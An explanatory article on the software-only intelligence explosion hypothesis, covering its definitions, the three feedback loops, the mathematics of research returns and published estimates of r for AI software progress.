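# The software-only intelligence explosion hypothesis

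## What the hypothesis claims

The software-only intelligence explosion hypothesis says that once AI systems can do the research that improves AI, progress could accelerate without new chips or data centres. These systems would find better ways to train and run AI models, and the improved models, being better researchers, would find the next improvements sooner. If each round comes faster than the last, AI could go from roughly human research ability to something far beyond it within months or a few years. Some writers call this a "software-driven" intelligence explosion.

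Suppose an AI company owns a fixed number of chips and runs 100,000 copies of its best model on them as researchers. The copies read results, write code and test ideas about training, and after some weeks they find a training method that reaches the old model's ability with half the computation. The company can now train a more capable model with its usual amount of computation, and copies of that model pick better experiments and make fewer mistakes. Or the copies might find a way to run the existing model on half as many chips, so that 200,000 copies fit where 100,000 did. Either way, the same chips now produce more research, and the improved workforce starts on the next problem, which will probably be harder than the last.

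The figure of 100,000 is, if anything, low. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates the possible workforce by counting tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI alone can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

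That calculation assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would cost no more to run than a present-day model, but it might cost far more. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that the first systems able to do the whole job might need thousands of seconds of "thinking" to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people, at least until running costs fell.

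### Good's argument, and what the software version changes

The idea dates back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

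"Unquestionably" is too strong, because machines that design better successors could still improve slowly. Each new design might take twice as long as the one before and bring half the gain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that the explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs short of something it needs.

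The software-only version requires a machine that can match the people who do AI research, whereas Good's required one that surpasses everyone at everything. It also doesn't require new hardware. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", so a better design would presumably mean manufacturing new circuitry. A present-day AI model is a very large file of numbers, and its successor can run on the same chips as soon as it is ready. This matters because, as Forethought notes, sceptics of an intelligence explosion have often based their argument on how slowly the world makes chips.

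Researchers hold the stock of chips fixed to see whether software progress alone could sustain an intelligence explosion, though nobody expects the stock to stay fixed in reality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, defends the assumption on practical grounds, because new chips are unlikely to become part of the feedback loop over the short periods that worry people. If companies do keep buying chips, an explosion becomes somewhat more likely.

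### Three feedback loops

Software is only one of the routes by which AI could improve AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, which differ mainly in how long one cycle takes.

In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, training data and everything else that isn't a chip. The main delay is the time needed to train a new leading model, about three months, and some improvements don't require training a new model. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the design work of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that existing factories make better chips. Factories can begin printing a new chip design within weeks, but a few new chips make little difference. Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate that printing as many chips as the world already has would take about a year. In the chip production loop,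 AI and robots build more factories and even mine the raw materials. A new chip factory takes years to build.

The software loop would probably also start first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies would be automating their own workflows, for which they can generate the training data themselves. Chip design is harder to learn from outside because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other firms, and testing a design means making something physical. Robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

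A short delay doesn't guarantee a sudden explosion, since each pass through the loop also has to bring a large enough gain, but it does explain why so much of the recent literature concentrates on software. Because the later loops would add to the earlier ones, Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of explosion. A software explosion needs only the first loop, an "AI-technology" explosion also needs better chip designs, and a "full-stack" explosion needs all three loops. Evidence against the software-only version therefore doesn't rule out the other two, and an argument that relies on robots building factories doesn't support the software-only hypothesis.

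### Software, automation and compute

"Software" is broader here than in everyday speech. It covers the design of the model, the algorithm that trains it, the choice and production of training data, and the programs around the finished model that let it search the web or work through a long task. Some software improvements come in pretraining, the long first training run on a large body of data. Others come in post-training, everything done to the model afterwards, such as fine-tuning it on examples or rewarding it for good answers.

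"Compute" means chips in use, and the term covers three uses that are easy to confuse. Training compute produces the model. Inference compute runs it, and so determines the size of an AI research workforce. Experiment compute tests research ideas, for instance by training a small model with a new method to see whether it improves results. All three draw on the same stock of chips, so a company that uses nearly all its chips to run AI researchers leaves them few for experiments. Tadepalli uses "compute" to mean inference compute only, and states that his model does not cover shortages of the other two.

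Full automation of AI research is the point at which AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. Eth and Davidson call systems that could do this ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". Cunningham and colleagues use the term "automatability" when AI can make at least equivalent improvements on its own at equal cost. They note that people might still keep their jobs because of regulation or slow adoption.

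### Three meanings of "explosion"

The word "explosion" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a forecast can be right on one and wrong on another.

The most practical definition of an intelligence explosion, used by Chan and colleagues, is a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. This speed-up is what matters to a government writing a law, but the number of years and months is vague. Chan and colleagues admit that there is still no precise test for the event, and Davidson and colleagues call any exact speed threshold "fairly arbitrary" and set none.

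Economists prefer to define the explosion as self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even though the supply of chips and human researchers does not grow. Tadepalli defines the software explosion this way. If A is software quality, roughly the amount of AI work that a given amount of compute yields, then progress is self-sustaining if the growth rate of A rises as A rises. This definition is exact, but it sets no minimum speed. A feedback loop that raised the growth rate from 10 per cent a year to 12 per cent over a decade would satisfy it, though hardly anyone would call that an explosion.

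Compressing years of AI progress into months doesn't obviously require progress to keep accelerating. If AI researchers replaced human ones and progress became ten times faster, years of work would fit into months even if the pace then stayed constant. Two papers co-written by Tom Davidson differ on whether this would count as an intelligence explosion. Davidson and colleagues say it could, while Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an explosion in their sense.

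In the strictest sense, an intelligence explosion is a singularity, meaning a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for this. In Tadepalli's model, any lasting acceleration also ends in a singularity, because he, like most others, uses equations in which the speed of progress is proportional to A raised to some power. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that other equations give growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Its main example sets the speed of progress equal to A times the logarithm of A.

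The curves differ in how long each doubling takes. The table shows three of them, all starting at A = 2, with time in arbitrary units.

| Speed of progress | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 | From 8 to 16 | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (exponential) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | infinite |
| A × log A | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.29 | infinite |
| A² | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |

Growth accelerates in both the middle and bottom rows, but only the bottom row has a singularity. In the middle row, the doublings get shorter so slowly that the total time still grows without limit. In the bottom row, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many of them fit into half a unit of time.

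Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The usual view is that a curve that rises to infinity might fit well for a while, perhaps over an enormous range of capability, and then fail near some limit. So pointing out that nothing real grows to infinity does not refute the hypothesis.

"Recursive self-improvement", often shortened to RSI, is even less consistently defined. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham 2026) compares definitions from Good to the present and finds that writers coined most of the terms and never used them again. Even the terms that survive have no fixed meaning. The economist William Nordhaus set the threshold for the "singularity" at economic growth of 20 per cent a year, while other economists use the word to mean actual infinity. ASARA first meant AI that can replace any remote research worker at a leading company. In a later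 report, Davidson and Tom Houlden raised the requirement to AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast.

Definitions of RSI vary just as widely. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes a widely read blog, uses it for AI systems that "help train their successors". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves "full" recursive self-improvement for systems that build their successors entirely by themselves. Ord applies the term even when people still do almost all the work, and whether or not the gains fizzle out. Even the narrowest sense in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes better chip designs and manufacturing processes, which puts it outside the software-only hypothesis. Researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that some writers use RSI for any feedback, some only for feedback strong enough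 to make growth faster than exponential, and some only for full autonomy. They and their co-authors stopped using it as a technical term. That seems wise, since two people may agree on all the facts even when one says that RSI began years ago and the other says it is still years away.

### The argument in five premises

Without the disputed words, the case for a software-only explosion comes down to five claims.

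1. AI systems come to do nearly all the research that improves AI software. They already write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to Chan and colleagues, but the premise also covers choosing the questions, designing the experiments and deciding what the results mean.

2. Better software means more AI research labour, or better AI research labour. "More" and "better" may not be interchangeable. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Many of the formal models count only the "more", and for that reason Ord thinks that they describe an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion.

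3. This labour grows fast enough to outrun the rising difficulty of new ideas. Researchers can find each improvement only once, and they have already picked some of the easy ones, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Economists sum up the contest in one number, the returns to research effort or r, and the loop accelerates if r is above 1.

4. Nothing else that research needs brings the loop to a halt. The main candidates are compute for experiments, data to train on, and the months that a long training run takes.

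5. There is a lot of room between the first fully automated research systems and the effective limits, meaning the highest software quality that anyone could reach on the same hardware.

Premises 1 and 2 describe a feedback loop of a kind common in technology. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design programs. Chan and colleagues think AI could differ in how much of the work of producing the next generation it would do itself. Premise 3 adds that the loop accelerates. If premise 3 is false, automation still causes a jump in the speed of progress, perhaps a big one, but progress then slows. If premise 5 is false, progress accelerates only briefly. Premise 4 is the most vulnerable of the five, because a serious shortage of any one input would make it false.

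## When the feedback loop accelerates and when it fades

Premise 3, that AI research labour outpaces the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, has a standard mathematical form. A toy example from Forethought illustrates it without algebra. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Papers are the only source of progress, and their only effect is to reduce the compute needed to run the researcher. After two papers, it needs half as much compute, so from the third month the same chips can run two researchers.

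Suppose two AI researchers each write one paper a month, and it takes six papers to halve the computing power needed to run a researcher. They finish in three months. Four researchers now fit on the same chips, but the next halving takes 18 papers, so they need four and a half months. The loop fades because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If each halving instead took one and a half times as many papers as the last, the loop would accelerate. Starting with one researcher, the first three halvings would take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, and the waits would shrink from 2 months to 1.5 and then to about 1.1. If the pattern continued for ever, infinitely many halvings would fit into eight months.

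The feedback loop accelerates if each halving takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and fades if it takes more. At exactly twice as many, every round would last two months and growth would be exponential.

### The law of motion

Most models of a software explosion express this race with an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed in the 1990s to explain the growth of whole economies. In the notation of Chan and colleagues, it is

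dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which software quality, A, rises. E is research labour, the amount of thinking that goes into research at a given moment.

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much a bigger workforce speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually put it below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, an effect called "stepping on toes". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for research across the whole economy. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses 0.6 for AI research, which means that doubling the workforce makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

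The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

If β is 0, an unchanging workforce improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time the software doubles in quality, so the software improves by the same absolute amount every year.

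In most fields, the only way to keep the growth rate up is to hire more researchers, because advances such as better seeds don't produce them. If the workforce grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows steadily too, at λ/β times the workforce's growth rate. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts β at 2.4 for the whole economy, which makes r about 0.3, so a research workforce growing at 4 per cent a year would raise technology by 1.25 per cent a year. In that steady state, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as the workforce, so r is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative effort doubles.

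### Closing the loop

AI research differs from plant science once AI systems do all of it, because better software then supplies more researchers. Chan and colleagues assume that research labour rises in proportion to software quality, so that E = kA for some constant k. Putting kA in place of E gives

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

A now appears only once, and the sign of its exponent determines whether the growth rate rises or falls as the software improves. The growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, which makes the exponent positive, and falls if λ is smaller. λ is greater than β exactly when λ/β, or r, is above 1, which is where the threshold in the literature comes from.

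The derivation assumes full automation. Before then, tasks that only people can do add a further condition. Chan and colleagues also leave out any shortage of data or compute for experiments.

When r is exactly 1, the two forces cancel and software grows exponentially. Such an exact balance would be a strange coincidence, but Forethought suggests it could happen if people restrained AI research whenever progress became frightening and relaxed the restraints whenever it seemed slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic.

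### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so it divides the time to the next doubling by the same factor. In their supplement, Chan and colleagues work through this calculation with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These values are averages of central estimates for three branches of AI research from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Ho and Whitfill of the research organisation Epoch AI.

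The two exponents differ by 0.39, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last (1/2^0.39 ≈ 0.76). Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency. The next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months. After eight and a half doublings, or about 17 months, the pace is ten times what it was at the start.

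If the same series continued, the pace of progress would become infinite at about 19 months, two months after it had risen tenfold. The calculation estimates how quickly progress could speed up while λ and β stay constant. They can't stay constant forever, because r must fall below 1 as software nears its effective limits.

The speed of the acceleration also depends heavily on the starting pace. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, but full automation would presumably raise it. Forethought roughly guesses that full automation would cut the doubling time to a month or two. Shortening the first doubling shortens all the later ones in proportion, so if the first took one month, the pace would rise tenfold from that higher starting point in under four months.

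### The trouble with λ above 1

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. For that to happen, researchers would have to help one another more than they get in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill call such a value unrealistic and attribute it to poor data, which can't determine the two exponents separately. They hope the ratio of the exponents is more reliable.

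The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate than λ or β alone because, if a field's workforce and software each grew at a steady rate, dividing the software growth rate by the workforce growth rate gives the ratio but not the separate values. The pair 1.40 and 1.01 and the pair 1 and 0.72 fit such a record equally well. Lowering λ attributes more of the decline in researchers' productivity to crowding and less to ideas getting harder to find, so the estimate of β must also fall. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same adjustment for the whole economy.

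The first three rows of the table therefore show the 17-month calculation with a more believable λ and the same r, and the last row shows a loop that fades. The first doubling takes 4.5 months in every row.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings until the pace is ten times faster | Months until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 8.5 | 17 |
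| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 12 | 23 |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.39 | 89% | 20 | 37 |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 123% | never | never |

With λ at 1, meaning that researchers neither help nor hinder one another, progress reaches the tenfold pace after 23 months instead of 17. With Forethought's value of 0.6, it takes just over three years. r determines whether the loop accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on λ − β, which shrinks along with λ when r stays the same.

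The doublings column matters at least as much as the months column. Eight and a half doublings make software about 370 times better, 12 make it about 4,000 times better, and 20 make it a million times better. If the effective limits allowed only a thousandfold improvement, progress could reach ten times its starting pace only in the first row. A lower λ therefore makes the argument depend more on premise 5, the claim that software can still improve a great deal.

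The acceleration can be hard to notice even when r is above 1. Forethought's median r is 1.2, but its median figures, adjusted for a fixed supply of experiment compute, give a difference of only 0.05 between the exponents that determine the acceleration. Each doubling then takes about 97 per cent as long as the one before. If r stayed at 1.2, software would still have to double 20 times before the pace of progress doubled. On those figures, nearly all the extra speed would come from the initial jump at full automation rather than from the feedback loop afterwards.

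### What fading looks like

In the last row of the table, successive doublings take 4.5, 5.5, 6.8 and 8.4 months, and the pace of progress has halved after about 19 months. In the equation, software still eventually passes any given level, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

A fading loop can still be fast for a while. Forethought gives an example with the same r of 0.7 but λ equal to 1, which makes each doubling take 35 per cent longer than the last. The fade is steeper than in the table because the gap between λ and β is wider. But Forethought supposes that full automation has already cut the first doubling to a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in less than a year.

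Forethought very roughly compares this with the yearly improvement of leading AI systems today, which includes gains from better and more numerous chips. The software progress would also start from AI that could already do the work of every researcher at an AI company. An r below 1 would refute the claim that progress keeps accelerating by itself, but it would offer only limited reassurance about the first year after full automation.

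### Reasons to use this equation, and where it breaks

The equation assumes that each doubling of cumulative effort doubles software quality a fixed number of times. Forethought defends this assumption on theoretical grounds. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each new idea takes more work. A typical idea also improves software by some percentage, so a steady stream of ideas produces exponential growth. Effort and quality can grow at different rates, and r is the growth rate of quality divided by that of cumulative effort.

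Other technologies provide some evidence. Over several decades, transistors and solar panels both became cheaper by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. But these curves track production rather than research, and people usually attribute them to practice on the factory floor. Data on whole economies are more relevant because they cover research. The number of researchers grew exponentially over the twentieth century, while income per person grew at a slower exponential rate. AI efficiency and the number of AI researchers have also both grown roughly exponentially. Forethought describes most of this support as speculative or indirect, and says the form of the equation is one of the likelier places for a mistake that would overturn its analysis.

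The extrapolation is long. Economists have tested such models against growth of a few per cent a year, as Chan and colleagues point out, whereas an intelligence explosion would involve growth many times faster. The equation also feeds every improvement back into research immediately, although real AI models arrive in generations. Ord examines this difference in detail.

The equation fails most obviously when the workforce increases suddenly. Suppose full automation multiplied research labour by a thousand overnight. The equation then multiplies the speed of progress by 1,000^λ, which is about 63 if λ is 0.6 but nearly 16,000 if λ is 1.40. In the second case, a doubling that takes 4.5 months today would take about 12 minutes, which is less time than many experiments take.

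Ho and Whitfill attribute the problem to the equation's lack of any limit on how much research can happen in parallel. However many brilliant researchers a company had, they would still need to run experiments and wait for the results, and some discoveries can only come after others. They also describe an alternative from Philip Trammell in which the current quality of software limits how much a burst of extra effort can achieve. This alternative avoids the absurd result but is harder to estimate from data. Until someone estimates it, the equation is a better guide to the loop's direction than to its speed in the first weeks after automation.

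### What software quality measures

The derivation treated A as a single number and made research labour proportional to it. Both assumptions are harder to justify than they look. Chan and colleagues say that A should cover gains in both efficiency and ability, and that nobody yet knows how to weigh one against the other.

In one of two simplified cases, all progress comes from more efficient inference, which only lets the company run more copies of the same model. Labour is then exactly proportional to A if each extra copy counts as an extra researcher.

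In the other case, all progress is in training efficiency, so the company gets a more capable model from the same training compute but no extra copies. Labour then stays proportional to A only if doubling training efficiency makes each AI researcher as useful as two of the old ones, an assumption Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable".

The condition that r is above 1 assumes that a doubling of training efficiency is worth one doubling of the research workforce. If it is instead worth c doublings, labour grows as A^c, the exponent in the growth equation becomes cλ − β, and the loop accelerates if c times r is above 1.

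Forethought's estimates can stand in for c. If the company uses the gain to train a better model, the estimate is about 1.7 based on small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 based on studies of how much more productive more capable people are. Forethought settles on 2. If the company uses the gain only to run more copies of an equally capable model, c would be between 0.5 and 1, because training compute depends on both the size of the model and the amount of data, while the compute needed to run the model depends only on its size. With the balance between size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in their 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, a fourfold gain in training efficiency might only halve the compute needed to run the model.

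With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, as in the 17-month calculation, progress reaches the tenfold pace in less than six months if c is 2. If c is 0.5, each doubling takes 24 per cent longer than the last, and the loop fades. Both calculations assume the same difficulty of finding new ideas and differ only in c, the rate at which training efficiency turns into research labour. The evidence on that rate consists of a few small experiments and an analogy with human workers.

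Another option is to make labour proportional to software quality by definition. Forethought does this by counting software as having doubled whenever an improvement speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of copies would. Someone still has to work out how many of these doublings a real improvement is worth. Forethought puts the doubling time of training efficiency at six months and chooses to count each of those doublings as two doublings of software as a whole, which gives software a doubling time of three months.

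Even estimates of recent progress depend heavily on the measure used. Forethought's earlier report cites a doubling time of about eight months for the training efficiency of language models. The amount of text that a dollar buys from models of equal performance doubled about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a model at a given level of ability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, which means it halved about every four months at the slowest and every five weeks at the fastest. Running costs are the more direct guide to how many AI researchers a company can afford to run, but the existing estimates of r for AI research come from training efficiency. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether estimates based on running costs would be similar.

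A deeper objection is that perhaps no number of ordinary researchers can equal an excellent one, which is the idea behind Tadepalli's comparison of first-year students with Alec Radford. Ho and Whitfill apply it to models, noting that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would arguably change very little. If that is right, there is no fixed exchange rate between quality and quantity, and a single figure for research labour obscures the most important factor, quality.

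Chan and colleagues see this as a reason the true r could be higher than the estimates, since a gain in ability would add more to research than the proportional assumption allows. Ho and Whitfill are less sure. They agree that intelligence may be extremely valuable in research, which would raise r. But if A measures intelligence, its past growth has to be measured in intelligence too, and intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r.

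The objection clearly weakens the case in which the mathematics is exact, where software gains only multiply the copies of one model. If that model can't find the important ideas, ten times as many copies may not find them either. The company would need to train a better model, and the link between A and research labour is still an assumption for that step.

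## What the historical data say about returns to research effort

Researchers can estimate r before research is fully automated, because r relates software progress to research effort regardless of who does the research. Data on human research should therefore give a first estimate. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of software in some field by the growth rate of research effort over the same years.

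Forethought also estimates r for computer algorithms in general. On problems with large datasets, the median family of algorithms became about 28 per cent more efficient each year. Between 1970 and 2014, programming jobs in the United States increased about 12-fold and bachelor's degrees in computer science about 25-fold, or roughly 7 per cent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4. Counting doublings, as the definition requires, gives about 3.6. Forethought strongly cautions readers about this estimate because the number of American programmers is a poor measure of the effort that went into improving algorithms.

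In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this kind of division a rough estimate. It gives r only when effort and software are both growing exponentially at steady rates. With many years of data, a statistician can instead fit the full equation from the previous section, allowing for random variation. When data are scarce, Erdil and colleagues recommend a Bayesian estimate, which starts with a wide range of plausible values and narrows it as far as the data permit.

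AI research mostly falls into the second group. Ho and Whitfill had only one average rate of software progress for each of their three fields, so they used the Bayesian method. They measured software quality by training efficiency, and research effort by the number of papers that OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, lists under headings such as "natural language processing" and "deep learning".

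### The published estimates

The table gives the main estimates. The ranges in the first three rows cover 90 per cent of the probability, and the last two rows are Forethought's overall judgements.

| Field | Source | Method | Central r | Range | Includes 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | Training efficiency against papers | 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 | No |
| Computer vision and reinforcement learning | Ho and Whitfill | Training efficiency against papers | 1.2 for the lower of the two | 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 | Yes, both |
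| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Epoch AI, cited by Forethought | Training efficiency against number of researchers | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Yes |
| Computer chess | Epoch AI, cited by Forethought | Similar statistical estimate | 0.8 | – | – |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | Epoch AI, cited by Forethought | Similar statistical estimate | 1.1 | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | Epoch AI, cited by Forethought | Similar statistical estimate | 1.6 | – | – |
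| Solvers for logic puzzles | Epoch AI, cited by Forethought | Similar statistical estimate | 3.5 | – | – |
| AI software, compute growing | Forethought | Judgement | – | 1 to 4 | Yes, at the edge |
| AI software, compute fixed | Forethought | Judgement | – | 0.5 to 2 | Yes |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, so Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion. But only the range for language models lies wholly above 1, and its lower end is just barely so. Tadepalli's separate estimate for efficiency gains, 1.07, is even closer to 1.

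Much of the uncertainty in r for language models could come from the measure of software progress alone. The estimated doubling time for their training efficiency is eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. If nothing else changed, a doubling time of 14 months would lower an r of 1.9 to about 1.1, and one of 5 months would raise it to about 3. That spans nearly the whole range in the table, even without any uncertainty about the count of papers.

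Chess has much better data on progress because engine ratings record improvement over time, whereas Ho and Whitfill had to assume that language-model software improved at a constant rate. Chess is also the only field in the table with a central estimate below 1. Forethought gives it less weight than computer vision because it is less similar to leading AI systems. That seems fair, but it is uncomfortable that the field with the best data has the lowest central estimate.

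Even the chess data show uneven progress. Erdil and colleagues track Stockfish, a free chess engine, from 2013 to 2024. Its efficiency rose gradually until 2020, then jumped when its developers introduced neural networks. An estimate based on data through 2019 would miss the jump, while one based on data through 2021 would weight it heavily.

### Who counts as a researcher

A count of papers on language models leaves out work in other fields that improved language models. The Transformer, the design behind present-day language models, uses "residual connections", shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers. Ho and Whitfill note that this idea owes a lot to computer vision, so the count leaves out the researchers behind it. Adding every computer vision paper would count too much, since many of them did nothing for language models. Chan and colleagues describe counting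 authors instead of papers, but that wouldn't solve either problem.

These omissions affect r only if the number of missing researchers grew at a different rate from the number counted. Suppose software doubled six times while the number of papers in a narrow field doubled four times. The estimated r would be 1.5, but if effort across all the contributing fields doubled only three times, the correct r is 2. This error is especially likely with young fields, which grow quickly because they start from almost nothing. Ho and Whitfill suspect that the true r is higher than their estimates for this reason. They also give the counterargument that ideas from outside the big AI companies may contribute less than one would expect from their number, because nobody knows whether those ideas work at the scale of a leading model.

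Economists have struggled for years to find data that match research effort to its results. Erdil and colleagues quote Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who looked for industries in which they could compare the two. Bloom's team wanted to include the falling price of light, but electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it, and they couldn't construct a series for the research behind all three. They reported only the cases in which they felt most confident.

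One way to choose between measures of research effort is to test which best predicts software progress, but Erdil and colleagues find that this often fails. In many cases, no measure fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. Effort obviously does matter, but when effort grows and software improves fairly smoothly for a decade, almost anything else that grew smoothly over the same period, such as the supply of chips, would fit as well.

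### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger computers, since the compute used in AI grew enormously over the years these estimates cover. This is the most serious rival explanation for that progress.

Estimates of software progress usually assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, so a method that halves the compute needed to train a small model also halves it for a huge one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, starting from a well-known estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the newer components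 saved less than half the compute, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain. Even after allowing for innovations they hadn't tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

Most of the gap comes from the Transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. In experiments, the Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times. At 2023 levels, even an early form of Transformer is an estimated 352 times as efficient. The measured gain from the Transformer therefore kept growing for years after it was published, because developers trained larger models.

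A 22,000-fold gain is about 14.4 doublings, and a 100-fold gain is about 6.6. By a rough calculation, if the same research effort had produced only the 100-fold gain, an r of 1.9 would fall to about 0.9.

That is probably too harsh for a company in the middle of a software explosion. Its stock of chips would be fixed but very large, so an invention as good as the Transformer would deliver its large-scale gain immediately. The company would lose only the later growth in that gain from adding compute, and a source of easy discoveries. Forethought suggests that each increase in hardware may have let researchers find algorithms that work only at the new scale and that nobody had looked for before. With the scale fixed, they would have to keep looking for algorithms at a scale they had already explored. The right value for a fixed stock is therefore below the historical estimate, though these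 experiments can't show how far below.

The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by present standards, and the figures for 2017 and 2023 come from extending the trend far beyond that size. Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured speed of progress depends on which older model is chosen for comparison. The same series of models can seem to improve exponentially against one baseline and not at all against another. Since r is proportional to that speed, estimates of r also depend on the choice of baseline.

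Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If so, growing compute raised both the number of valuable ideas researchers found and the measured value of each.

### Giving compute its share of the credit

Ho and Whitfill's second estimate treats compute as a research input in its own right. Instead of counting papers, they look at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, and assume that research output depends on both staff and compute. They express growth as continuous yearly rates:

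- OpenAI's spending on compute grew at a rate of 1.3, or about 3.7-fold a year.
- Its staff grew at 0.85, or about 2.3-fold a year.
- The training efficiency of language models grew at 1.1, or about threefold a year.

To combine staff and compute into one measure of research effort, Ho and Whitfill need to know how much each contributes. In a competitive market, a company should spend on each input in proportion to its contribution, so they estimate compute's contribution from its share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which puts compute's share at 59 per cent. Counting only research staff, adding their equity in the company and using a broader definition of research raises the share to about 75 per cent. Ho and Whitfill use the midpoint, 67 per cent.

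Research effort then grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year, and r is

1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

This is already slightly below 1, even with compute growing. In a software-only explosion, compute for experiments stays fixed and only research labour grows. Ho and Whitfill's baseline is the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard one in economics, in which extra labour always helps but helps less when compute doesn't grow with it. With compute responsible for two-thirds of research output, doubling the labour alone raises effective research effort by only about 26 per cent. The value of r that matters for the explosion is then a third of the original:

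0.33 × 0.96 ≈ 0.32

If OpenAI's staff received all the credit for progress, r would be 1.1 / 0.85, or about 1.3. With the same record of progress, r is 0.96 if compute gets its share of the credit, and 0.32 if compute also stops growing. The last figure varies only from 0.23 to 0.40 across Ho and Whitfill's range of compute shares.

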